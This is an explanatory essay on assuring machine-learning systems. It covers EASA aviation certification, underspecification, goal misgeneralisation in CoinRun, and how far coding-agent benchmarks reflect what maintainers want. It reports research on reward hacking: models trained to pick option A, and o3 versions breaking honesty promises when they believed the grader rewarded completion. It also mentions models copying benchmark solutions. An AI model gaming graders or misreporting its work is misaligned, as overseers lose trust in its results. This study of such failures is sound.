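Engineers who write conventional aircraft software can trace each piece of source code to a requirement it serves. But in their *ARP6983 / ED-324* slides (2025), the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE point out that people can't directly understand a trained model's complex design, or directly trace the low-level design the machine produced to what the aircraft needs. For example, a reviewer can read every parameter in the collapse detector without finding one that deals with fainting.

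"Learning assurance" is EASA's substitute. It consists of checks on the requirements, the data, the training and the finished model, each of which leaves evidence for the certifying authority. The fullest available account is the second issue of EASA's concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024, which covers systems that assist people or work with them. For the cockpit version of the collapse detector, the steps would run as follows:

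| Step | What the company does | Data it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Define the operating conditions | Lists the ranges of light, vibration, eyewear and so on | None |
| Validate the requirements | Has experts review the list and the other requirements | None |
| Check the data | Looks for gaps, wrong labels and overlap between sets | All three sets |
| Train the model | Fits candidates and compares them | Training and validation sets |
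| Verify the model | Measures the chosen model, then the version converted for the aircraft | Test set and special test cases |
| Verify the system | Tests it on aircraft hardware with the real camera | Tests based on the requirements |

**Operating conditions.** The company first describes the conditions under which the whole system should work, then a separate set for the part that contains the model. The second set includes details that matter only to the model, such as the camera's contrast and the blur from vibration. It also records where the range of one condition depends on another. The model's range may be narrower than the system's. For example, the company could exclude periods when pilots wear oxygen masks, provided the rest of the system handles those periods safely. Writing such descriptions is difficult enough to have its own research literature. *Formulating a Learning Assurance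 Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), for example, proposes formal ways to do it and tries them on a collision-avoidance function.

**Requirements.** EASA next asks the company to validate its requirements by having suitable experts check whether they are correct and complete. This is validation in the engineers' sense, and it happens before the company trains the model. An airline pilot on the review panel might mention that European rules let one pilot nap in the seat during quiet parts of a flight. The company would then add a requirement that the model distinguish a sleeping pilot from one who has collapsed.

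The experts will miss some conditions. EASA calls a case a "novelty" if it falls within every listed range but would fall outside if one more condition had been listed. For example, if nobody thought of face coverings, a pilot in a surgical mask is a novelty, because the light and vibration are normal but the mask hides half the face from the model.

The company then checks whether its data cover the conditions. One method is to divide the range of each condition into bands and count the examples in every combination. With six conditions and ten bands each, there are a million combinations, so 10,000 test clips would leave at least 99% of them empty. EASA also asks developers to confirm they have evaluated the model across all pairs of conditions. Six conditions make 15 pairs with 100 combinations each, or 1,500 in total, and 10,000 clips might cover those. But a test of pairs can miss a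 failure that needs three things to happen at once, such as the shifting wind, landing on one leg and wet runway that the A320 had at Warsaw.

There is no formula for how much coverage is enough. A European research project on approving machine learning found that developers must assess completeness case by case, using several methods and, usually, a lot of expert judgement.

For safety-related uses, the test set may not share any examples with the training or validation sets. Less critical systems may be allowed some overlap. EASA also wants a degree of statistical independence. The company's data would lack this if different clips of the same pilot were in both the training and test sets, as with the repeated scans of one patient in Kästner's example. Ideally the test data are real, with synthetic data added for extreme conditions. Real data would be hard to find for the collapse detector,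 since very few cameras have recorded a pilot collapsing at the controls.

During training, the word returns to its machine-learning sense, as the company trains candidate models and compares them on the validation set. Within about a dozen pages, EASA uses "validate" for a review of requirements by experts and "validation data set" for the examples that help to choose a model. Readers can tell the two senses apart from the context, but a company that gives its certification staff a summary headed "validation results" should say which it means.

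EASA calls measuring the model's performance on the test set "learning process verification". Kuwajima and colleagues' approach would suggest the same classification, and it makes sense here because experts have already validated the requirements and checked the data against them.

Besides the test score, the company must show that small disturbances to the input, such as camera noise, don't change the model's answer much. It must also test the model in adverse conditions, on inputs outside the intended range, and on inputs designed to fool it.

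If a poor result leads the developers to change the data or the settings, the test set may no longer be valid, and EASA warns that they may need a new one. But the company does plan to use the test set twice. The trained model has to be converted to run on the aircraft's computer, which may do arithmetic less precisely, so the company tests the converted model on the same clips and explains any difference in the results. This reuse is harmless as long as the developers don't use the first score to improve the model. Using the same clips makes it easier to see whether the conversion changed the model.

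**Verification of the system.** The company then installs the converted model on the aircraft hardware, and later integrates it into its subsystem with the real camera and realistic connections to other equipment. It tests the model against all its requirements at each stage, and finally verifies those requirements in the complete system by traditional methods. It also reviews the earlier work to confirm that the test set covered the intended conditions, which EASA calls "verification of verification".

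### How much can a test set prove in an aircraft?

EASA asks for a mathematical guarantee as well. Developers should provide a "generalisation bound", a limit on how much worse the model could do in operation than it did during development. A classic form of the bound uses the VC dimension of a family of models, the largest number of examples for which some model in the family can reproduce every possible set of labels. For a yes-or-no task with *N* training examples and a VC dimension of *d*, the gap between training error and future error is, with probability at least 1 − δ, less than

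√( (*d* ln(2*N*/*d*) + ln(1/δ)) / *N* )

Suppose the collapse detector has a VC dimension of one million, which is modest for a neural network. With a million training clips, the formula limits the gap to 83 percentage points, which is useless. With 100 million clips, the limit is still 23 points. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for large models unless developers have an unreasonable amount of data.

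It therefore allows developers to rely for now on bounds from the test set, such as Hoeffding's inequality, which don't depend on the model's complexity. Sensitivity depends only on the 500 collapses, so Hoeffding's margin for it is 6.1 points, and the true figure could be as low as 92%. EASA's definition of generalisation assumes that future video comes from the same population as the data, so neither kind of bound covers the pilot in the surgical mask.

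Even if the model made no mistakes on 10,000 independent clips, the company could be 95% confident only that its error rate was below about 3 in 10,000. At one judgement a minute, that allows roughly one error every 56 hours. Aviation authorities expect a catastrophic failure of a large aircraft's system to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Engineers of conventional systems don't meet that figure by testing alone either, but they can rely on redundancy and on software they can trace and inspect.

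### The joint standard

The standard ARP6983/ED-324 would turn much of this approach into detailed instructions for manufacturers. SAE International and EUROCAE, which set standards for the aerospace industry, have run a joint committee on AI since 2019. According to their August 2025 slides, the committee limits the standard's first issue to models that are trained on labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service.

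The standard also limits the risk. Aviation engineers grade systems from A to E by how severe the effects of a failure could be, with A for catastrophes, and manufacturers may not use the standard for systems graded A or B. In a cockpit with two pilots, if the detector misses one pilot's collapse, the other can fly the aircraft. In an aircraft with one pilot and an autopilot that takes over only when the detector raises an alarm, a miss could kill everyone on board. The same model with the same test score might therefore fall within the standard in the first aircraft and outside it in the second, which could split the company's market.

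According to the committee, a deployed model is software that is "either correct and qualified", possibly with known problems on record, or incorrect and not qualified. The slides also equate safety in machine learning with "performance at thresholds and error acceptance", so a correct model is one whose error rate stays within an agreed limit, like the batch of fuses that may contain one defect in a thousand. The committee leaves setting that limit to the assessment of the whole system. This meaning of "correct" is closer than it sounds to Kästner's view that developers shouldn't call models correct or buggy.

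The standard has taken longer than planned. SAE's first ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and at that point the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists the document as a draft and gives a target of 31 December 2026.

EASA's rules are also unfinished. The 2024 concept paper is not a regulation, although the agency can refer to it in individual certification projects. In June 2026 EASA (2026) opened a consultation on a third issue of the paper, which adds reinforcement learning (training by reward) and systems that may operate with no person present. The agency published its first proposed regulation on AI in November 2025. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported that the comment period had closed in March and that responses were still to come. A second proposal will apply the general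 requirements to particular parts of aviation.

### The people in the cockpit

The first issue of the joint standard leaves out human factors, though the committee is preparing a separate report on them. A manufacturer that followed the standard alone could therefore produce an accurate system that its users find hard to work with, as happened in the Thai clinics.

EASA covers the subject in its concept paper and in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities. In the conference paper, EASA (2026) warns that placing a human "in the loop" isn't enough. It suggests that authorities ask manufacturers whether the person's expected role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations, what the system should *not* be used for, and how the operator will detect declining performance after the system enters service.

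For the collapse detector, those questions concern the false alarms. With a camera on each of two pilots, the model would make 960 judgements during an eight-hour flight and raise about ten false alarms, each requiring one pilot to look across and check on the other. That might be tolerable over the Atlantic but dangerous in the last minutes before landing, when both pilots are busy. The company could silence the alarm near the ground, where a collapse is most dangerous, or sound it only after the model flags two minutes in a row, which would delay every real warning. To choose, it would have to observe how crews respond to the alarm in a simulator.

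## Models with equal held-out scores and different behaviour

A company could train its collapse detector twice on the same clips and get two models that each detect 490 of the 500 test collapses but respond differently to a pilot in a surgical mask. Machine-learning researchers call this problem underspecification. The training data and the held-out score do not determine which of many possible models the developers will get. Underspecification can occur even when every label is right, so it differs from the fault in the hospital algorithm.

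### Fifty networks with one test score

A neural network's parameters start at random values, and its training examples usually arrive in random order. A number called the random seed determines both, so developers who change only the seed get a different network from the same data and code. They often treat such networks as interchangeable because their held-out scores are almost the same.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues tested whether models with equal held-out scores behave the same way. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed. They also took BiT, a larger model already trained on 300 million other images, and repeated the last stage of its training 30 times with different random starts.

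They then tested all 80 networks on harder images. Some were ImageNet test photographs that a program had pixelated, blurred, or altered in contrast or brightness. Others came from ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives the average accuracy and, in brackets, the standard deviation across networks, in percentage points.

| Test images | ResNet-50 (50 networks) | BiT (30 networks) |
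|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

Every ResNet-50 did much worse on pixelated photographs, which is the familiar effect of distribution shift. The networks' scores also varied more than they did on ordinary photographs. If the scores followed a bell curve, the best of the fifty networks got about 25% of the pixelated photographs right and the worst about 14%. Their accuracy on ordinary photographs differed only slightly, and those differences did not reliably predict which networks would do better on the pixelated ones.

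The seed affected scores much less for brightness and ObjectNet, at least on average. Even there, models with similar scores made different mistakes. Two ResNet-50s gave different answers on 16% of the ordinary photographs and 51% of the ObjectNet ones. BiT's extra data made it far more accurate on every test, but its scores still varied with the seed, and they varied more than ResNet-50's when the contrast was changed.

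The same team made ten versions of a model for diabetic eye disease that differed only in the random starting values for the last stage of training. The training photographs came from the same American network and Indian hospitals as those used for the system that Google took to Thailand. The team tested each version on photographs from a type of camera that was absent from the training data, and scored it by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen diseased eye above a randomly chosen healthy one.

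The ten scores varied more on the 287 photographs from the new camera than on the 3,712 in the ordinary test set. After allowing for the smaller sample, the researchers calculated that chance would produce such a difference less than 1% of the time. Two of the versions gave similarly reliable probabilities on the four familiar cameras but clearly different ones on the new camera. With the same referral threshold, a clinic that bought the new camera might refer more or fewer people depending on the random seed the developer used.

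The evidence was weaker for a model that identified skin conditions. Accuracy varied more between versions on some skin types than it did overall, but small samples could explain most of the difference.

### Why training does not settle the choice

D'Amour and colleagues also illustrate the cause with a simple model of an epidemic. The forecaster has to estimate the transmission rate β and the average number of days *D* for which a patient stays infectious. Early on, when almost everyone can still catch the disease, the number of infected people grows at a daily rate of

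β − 1/*D*

Suppose this rate is 0.2, so that infections double about every three and a half days. The data fit β = 0.3 and *D* = 10, because 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. They fit β = 0.6 and *D* = 2.5 equally well, because 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. A forecaster who holds out some of the early counts and tests both versions on them will find no difference. But in this model the largest share of the population infected at one time is

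1 − (1 + ln β*D*) / β*D*

which is 30% for the first version and 6% for the second. In a city of a million people, the hospitals would have to prepare for either 300,000 infections at once or 63,000.

A forecaster needs two numbers but can estimate only the growth rate from the early counts. In the team's simulation, the forecast depended on the starting value that the fitting program happened to use for *D*, the length of time patients stay infectious. More counts from the same weeks would not have helped to choose between the forecasts, but a doctor could have done so by measuring *D* in patients.

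A neural network often has more parameters than training examples, so a huge number of parameter settings fit the data well, and the settings training ends with depend partly on the ones it started with. The held-out score can identify models that have overfitted, but it can't distinguish between the rest. If two models score well and one recognises a cup by its outline and the other by its texture, nothing in training or held-out testing favours the model that uses the outline.

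In an underspecified problem, unlike the hospital's, a model that behaves as people want may score as well as the others on held-out data. Developers can then choose that model without losing held-out accuracy, provided they can identify it by something other than its held-out score.

D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests, which evaluate a model on inputs chosen to check a particular requirement. A stress test can score groups of examples separately or change the conditions, as the new camera did. It can also alter one detail of an input and check whether the answer changes when it shouldn't. The maker of the spam filter could replace "Gerald" with "Susan" in a thousand messages. If many verdicts change, the filter is relying on the name.

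Later work found that the seed can matter even on familiar data. For *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues trained 1,500 models on medical images, in groups of 50 that differed only in the starting values of the last layer. In the main experiments, statistical tests found no significant differences in accuracy within a group, except for two models. Yet the share of images whose diagnosis depended on the choice of model ranged from 1.2% in one blood-cell group to 50% in one breast-ultrasound group.

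More accurate models disagreed less, so better training reduces the problem. A hospital could also run several models and send a doctor the images on which they disagree, but this would miss images that all the models get wrong in the same way.

### The coin at the end of the level

In reinforcement learning, developers train a program, called an agent, by letting it act and rewarding good results. Researchers used to train and test agents on the same video games, so an agent could score well by memorising the levels. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced a game called CoinRun to measure performance on levels that an agent had never seen.

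CoinRun is a video game in which a program can generate as many levels as researchers want. The character starts at the far left and has to get past obstacles and monsters to a coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward. Cobbe's team trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and, to detect memorisation, tested them on new levels from the same generator. Agents with fewer than 4,000 training levels overfitted substantially, and a gap between training and test performance remained even at 16,000. Agents that trained on a new level every time did best on the test levels.

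In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels of a later version of the game, again with the coin always at the end. They then moved the coin to a random place that the agent could reach. The agents still dodged monsters and jumped over obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and published exact rates. Their agent collected the moved coin in 59.1% of 50,000 levels. A program that only moved and jumped to the right collected it in 55.5%, because the coin often lay in its path. The trained agent's small advantage may have come only from its skill at avoiding monsters. Some of its misses were deaths. Langosco's team counted only levels in which the agent missed the coin and still reached the end, so the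 two teams' rates are not comparable.

Langosco's team also made the wall at the end of the level passable, to test whether the agent was heading for it. The agent ran straight through the wall all 114 times it got there. "Keep going right" describes its behaviour better than "go to the wall", and much better than "get the coin".

This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system stays capable in a new situation but pursues an unintended goal. An agent that got stuck would have failed in a more ordinary and usually less dangerous way. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines a goal by behaviour, so the term doesn't imply that the agent wants anything. The paper also stresses that goal misgeneralisation can happen when the specification is correct, as in CoinRun, where the designers rewarded exactly what they wanted in every training level.

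When Langosco's team placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agents missed it far less often, and randomizing more levels helped further. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021) is an early account of the work. A commenter read its chart as showing that randomizing the coin in 2% of levels had cut the failures to about a third.

### Why unseen levels cannot separate the two goals

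Two agents could be equally good at running and jumping while one heads for the coin and the other for the end of the level.

1. The generator puts the coin at the end of every level.
2. In every level it produces, both agents therefore take the same route and collect the coin.
3. Both receive the same reward throughout training, so the reward gives no reason to favour the first agent.
4. The held-out levels come from the same generator, so the coin is at the end of those too.
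5. The agents get the same score on any held-out set, whether it has a hundred levels or a billion.

The statistical guarantee for held-out data holds for both agents, since each will do as well as its score suggests on future levels from this generator. Those levels have new platforms and monsters, but they don't differ from the training levels in the one way that would distinguish the agents' goals.

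A few moved coins in the test set might not be enough to reveal the problem, just as the spam filter's overall score hid its poor performance on Portuguese. Suppose the coin has been moved in 200 of 10,000 test levels, and the agent that heads for the end misses 90 of those coins but does everything else perfectly. It scores 99.1%, which most developers would be happy with.

The same arithmetic applies to training. An agent that falls short by only 0.9 points on average is already close to the best possible, so a method that maximises average reward may produce such an agent. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies methods that instead concentrate training on the situations where an agent falls furthest short of what it could have achieved. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation can persist when training comes close to maximising the average, but not when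 it comes close to minimising the worst expected shortfall. In small grid worlds, existing methods of this kind prevented misgeneralisation better than ordinary random variation of the training situations, though they did not always find the ideal policy. They also need a simulator that can move the coin.

### How far broader data help

In the case of the coin, CoinRun's test was too narrow, and developers should have held out more varied data. The 2% result shows how little variation this can take. Shah and colleagues found the same in another game, in which an agent had to collect apples and could pick up shields for protection against monsters. An agent trained on 25-step episodes, when monsters were nearly always around, kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, but an agent trained on 100-step episodes did not.

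But moving the coin separates it only from the end of the level. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes where the reward was a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time. Whether this was a mistake depends on whether the designers wanted yellow things or lines, and the training mazes don't show which. Even in CoinRun, running past the coin would be right if a games studio wanted the agent to check whether players can finish each level.

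To build the broader test, somebody therefore has to know what the system is for and notice which features have always appeared together. Datanami (2020) quotes D'Amour's team as saying that the differences a medical model must handle "will depend on the details of the deployment and the goals of the practitioners". The team favours stress tests that represent these requirements over a standard set of benchmarks, and Discover's *Google Reveals Major Hidden Weakness In Machine Learning* quotes their warning that covering the possible failures well is "a major challenge". The airline pilot who told the collapse detector's review panel about napping was helping with this work, which engineers would call validating the requirements.

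Sometimes very little information is missing. Armstrong and colleagues, whose company owns the method they tested, let an agent explore 50 levels where the coin had been moved, but gave it no reward there. Their software produced two candidate goals, with an image to illustrate each. A person could then pick the correct goal, but only if they knew the purpose of the game. After further training on the correct goal, the agent collected the coin in 71.7% of levels.

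### From small agents to language models

Unlike a CoinRun agent, which learns from scratch and from reward alone, a language model has already learned from a vast amount of text, and a user can tell it in words what to do. These advantages might prevent such a crude mistake.

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, ran an experiment on language models that closely resembles CoinRun. They turned school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and trained models with rewards for correct answers, which were always option A. They then tested the models on 135 new problems with the options shuffled.

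The accuracy of Llama 3.1-8B fell from 82% to 31%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and it chose A 94% of the time. Some models worked out the right number in their written reasoning and then chose A anyway. Testing on new problems with the answer still at A would not have revealed this. But the larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems after the same training. Size seems to have helped in that family, though the largest Qwen2.5 model in the study has 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

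The researchers then trained the affected models on shuffled answers. Some recovered, but two versions of a small Qwen2.5 model still chose A on about 84% of 50 questions from other subjects. A developer who tested only on mathematics could overestimate how much the retraining had fixed.

The evidence on random seeds is also mixed. *PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) compared 50 training runs of small language models and found that they mostly developed in very similar ways, with a few outliers. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that larger models with different seeds grew more alike again late in training, while smaller ones never did. Both results suggest that training with different seeds can produce models with a fairly similar general command of language.

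Behaviour that the training loss measures less directly seems to vary more. D'Amour and colleagues made 100 versions of the early language model BERT that were about equally good at judging whether two sentences had similar meanings. The versions' links between professions and gender had a correlation of 0.7 with American employment figures in some cases and 0.3 in others. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports an extreme case in which changing only the seed changed a small Llama model's harmfulness score from 0.73 to 0.82. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, found that separate pretraining runs on the same data can produce models that refuse different harmful requests, even after identical safety training. Most of these models had a billion parameters or fewer, because training a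 leading model several times to compare seeds would be very expensive.

Language models also go through several stages of training, and the order may matter. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to find coloured shapes in mazes, often with one target first and another later. Goals from the first stage persisted after the second. Shape usually influenced the agents more than colour, the reverse of what Langosco's team saw with the yellow gem. Developers therefore can't safely assume that a rule of thumb from one system applies to another. But a simple model of the training history predicted much of the agents' behaviour in new mazes, which suggests that developers may eventually be able to forecast some of these failures.

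Unlike the CoinRun agent, a more capable model may learn to work out what its grader (the process that scores its answers) will reward, and do that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, point out that such a model behaves the same as one that follows its developers' intentions whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Adding more kinds of task may not separate the two, because a grader scores the new tasks as well. *Physics of RL*, which uses a simplified mathematical model, suggests that more diverse training makes this kind of reward-seeking more likely. Working out what the grader will reward can still succeed when the game changes, unlike a strategy tied to one game.

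To separate the two possibilities, Højmark's team changed what the model believed about the grader. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training, and trained copies of each on invented documents. Some documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task, and others said it rewarded honesty. The team then gave the copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest.

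| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The effect of the belief grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The researchers tested unreleased versions of o3 with artificial beliefs, so the figures don't measure how often the finished model would break a promise. They show that the grader's influence can grow as a model trains. The researchers found this by varying something that an ordinary held-out set of coding tasks would have kept the same.

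## Coding agents: passing tests and satisfying maintainers

A coding agent is a language model that can read a software project's files, edit them and run commands. Anyone can run a program to see what it does, and programmers already write automatic tests for their own code, which benchmark designers have used to score agents. But the people who maintain a project also need code they can read and extend, and an agent can pass every test without writing such code.

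### How SWE-bench Verified scores a repair

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem began with a report of a bug or missing feature, which a human developer then resolved. In one case, the web framework Django queried its database during a login even when the request contained no username. The developer added two lines that stop the login early if the username or password is missing.

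Researchers give the agent the report and a copy of the project from before the repair. They run two groups of unit tests (short programs that each run one part of the software and check the result) on the agent's version. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* calls them FAIL_TO_PASS and PASS_TO_PASS tests. The FAIL_TO_PASS tests come from the human repair, and they fail on the old code and pass once the fault is gone. For Django, such a test could attempt a login without a username and count the database queries. The PASS_TO_PASS tests pass before and after the human repair, so a failure means the agent has broken something else. The agent sees neither group, and its repair counts only if every test passes.

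"Verified" in the name SWE-bench Verified refers to the problems, not the repairs. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems from the original benchmark, and OpenAI kept 500 that seemed clear and fair.

The tests serve as a specification, much as Kuwajima and colleagues proposed for test data. They define what the program must do with certain inputs. They don't cover what it does with other inputs, whether the code follows the project's conventions, whether the documentation explains the change, or whether the next programmer will understand it.

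### Fifteen attempts, none ready to use

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compared the two standards in its *Research Update* (2025). Staff gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early that year, 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken human maintainers 1.3 hours on average. METR scored the model's work with hidden tests written by the original developers, as SWE-bench does, though the tasks were not from SWE-bench.

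One task was to write a function that returns part of a text without splitting an emoji. A family emoji looks like one character but is several characters joined together. The developer's 26 tests check, for example, that the first three characters of "hello" are returned as "hel" and that the family emoji stays whole, but a function with no documentation could pass them all.

The agent passed every test for a task 38% of the time. METR's staff then read 15 of its attempts, each at a different task. They judged that none of the 15, including the four that had passed the tests, was fit to merge into the project's official code without further work.

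| Problem found by reviewers | 11 attempts that failed the tests | 4 attempts that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function wrong or missing | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting and similar faults | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

Passing the tests was a good sign that the core function worked, but METR could infer little from it about the requirements in the other four rows. A maintainer wants all five requirements met. If an agent had an 80% chance of satisfying each one, independently of the others, it would satisfy all five only 33% of the time.

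The reviewers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to finish each of the four passing attempts, about a third of the average time a human had taken to complete a task, so the agent's work could still have been useful. Four attempts is also a very small sample, the reviewers didn't maintain these projects, and both projects have stricter standards than most software.

### Would the maintainers merge it?

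For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR then had four active maintainers of SWE-bench projects review 296 AI-written repairs, covering 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change, and "main" is the official version of the code. Two of the maintainers work on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest. The repairs came from OpenAI's GPT-5 and four Anthropic models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.7 Sonnet, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5.

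METR didn't tell the maintainers who had written each repair, and mixed in 47 of the original human repairs. It asked them to ignore missing tests, the most common fault in the earlier study. For the main analysis, it sent them only AI repairs that had passed the hidden tests and counted the rest as failures.

The maintainers accepted 68% of the human repairs, all of which had been merged into these same projects years before. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 68%, so that a model with 34% would score 50%. After this correction, the models' maintainer scores were on average 24 percentage points below their automatic test scores. Without it, the gap was 35 points. Together, the two gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of the problems, and that maintainers would have merged a repair for about 23%, or 34% after the correction. METR says that roughly half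 of test-passing repairs fell short, but the corrected averages imply a share nearer two in five.

Maintainers mainly rejected repairs because they didn't properly fix the fault, broke other code, or had poor code quality, such as being long-winded or ignoring the project's standards. The mix of reasons varied by model. Maintainers accepted hardly more repairs from Opus 4 than from 3.7 Sonnet, but on many problems where 3.7 Sonnet had failed the tests, Opus 4 failed only on code quality. Sonnet 4.5's improvement was mostly in code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

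Forecasts depend heavily on which standard is used. METR often expresses a model's ability as the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. For Sonnet 4.5, this length was about 50 minutes when judged by the automatic tests and 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers' decisions, though METR warns that the individual estimates are unstable.

The models may have been capable of better work. Each had one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and revises. METR thinks that better instructions could remove many of the faults. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, so a new test is needed before applying the study's proportions to the agents of late 2026.

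### Noise and style

The maintainers rejected a third of the code their own projects had already accepted, so their judgments are an imperfect measure of code quality. They were looking at old problems without the automatic checks that normally accompany a review, and two good programmers can disagree about whether a change is tidy enough.

METR's correction handles this noise only under certain assumptions. Let *g* be the share of AI repairs that are good enough, and suppose maintainers accept good repairs 68% of the time and bad ones with probability *b*. The acceptance rate will then be

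0.68*g* + *b*(1 − *g*)

METR in effect sets *b* to zero, so an acceptance rate of 34% gives *g* = 50%. But a reviewer who sometimes rejects good code probably accepts some bad code too. If *b* is 10%, the same 34% gives *g* = 41%, and METR's correction overstates the models' performance. The correction could also understate it, because the human repairs are already in the projects. A maintainer who recognised one would be inclined to accept it, which would make 68% too high a standard for unfamiliar code.

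The 68% is uncertain because it is based on 47 repairs. Its 95% margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way, which METR's error bars don't include. If the true figure were 55%, the bottom of that range, the average gap between tests and maintainers would shrink from 24 points to about 16. The noise would have to be much larger to eliminate the gap.

Matters of taste don't seem to explain most of the rejections. Maintainers also rated how close each repair was to being fit to merge, and about 85% of the human repairs scored 80% or more. When METR counted every AI repair above 80% as a success, the models' scores were still roughly half their scores on the automatic tests. If most rejections had been about taste, this more lenient measure should have closed the gap. The technology news site The Decoder also pointed out that many of the rejections were for functional errors.

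Maintainers need some of what outsiders call style. Whoever maintains pytest will have to change this code for years, and a repair that duplicates an existing function gives them two places to change. METR's 2025 update raises the possibility that such standards will matter less once AI agents maintain the code, but describes this as somewhat unlikely.

### Faulty tests and leaked answers

OpenAI had other reasons for abandoning the benchmark. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026, and the company wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models. At least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of these problems, which is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark.

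Some tests were too narrow. In a problem from the code checker pylint, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but the problem description never mentions that name, so an agent that solves the problem using a function with a different name fails. Other tests were too wide, such as those for a change in which a developer had fixed three faults in a mathematics library at once. The problem description covered only one of the faults, but the tests checked all three.

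OpenAI also found that models had been trained on the answers to some problems, since the projects are public, so those problems were no longer held-out data. GPT-5.2 reproduced the two-line repair for missing usernames in Django when given a fragment of the report. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced other repairs in similar detail.

Unfair tests lower a model's score and leaked answers raise it, so the two faults can partly hide each other. METR was studying a different fault, which would remain even if engineers corrected every test and replaced every problem with one that no model had seen. The score would then fairly measure how often an agent's code does what the tests require, but a maintainer could still find the code unusable.

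Unfair tests affect METR's study only because METR assumed that maintainers would have rejected every repair that failed the tests. When METR checked 27 problems, it found one where the tests had rejected a valid repair, and adjusting for that rate changed the results little. OpenAI's audit suggests that the rate may be higher on hard problems, in which case METR's 24-point figure is somewhat too high. The assumption does not affect how maintainers judged the repairs that passed.

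OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. An earlier independent audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the ranking service Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

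This time engineers also flagged tests that checked too little, so an incomplete repair could pass. They chose this as the main problem in 9.4% of the tasks. Such gaps help explain how maintainers could find that a repair had passed every test without fixing the bug. OpenAI attributes much of the trouble to developers having written the tests to check one particular change, rather than to define what any acceptable solution must do.

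### Twice the output at one company

Benchmarks use old problems, but by 2026 researchers could also study what happened when whole companies let agents write their code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked them to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

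Pull requests per active developer roughly doubled, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, by which time the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-written. The median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61, which suggests that developers were not meeting the target just by splitting the same work into smaller pieces. It is less certain how much of the increase AI caused. Comparing developers with colleagues in the same month gives a gain of about 1.5 times. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at once, and AI may or may not have contributed to it.

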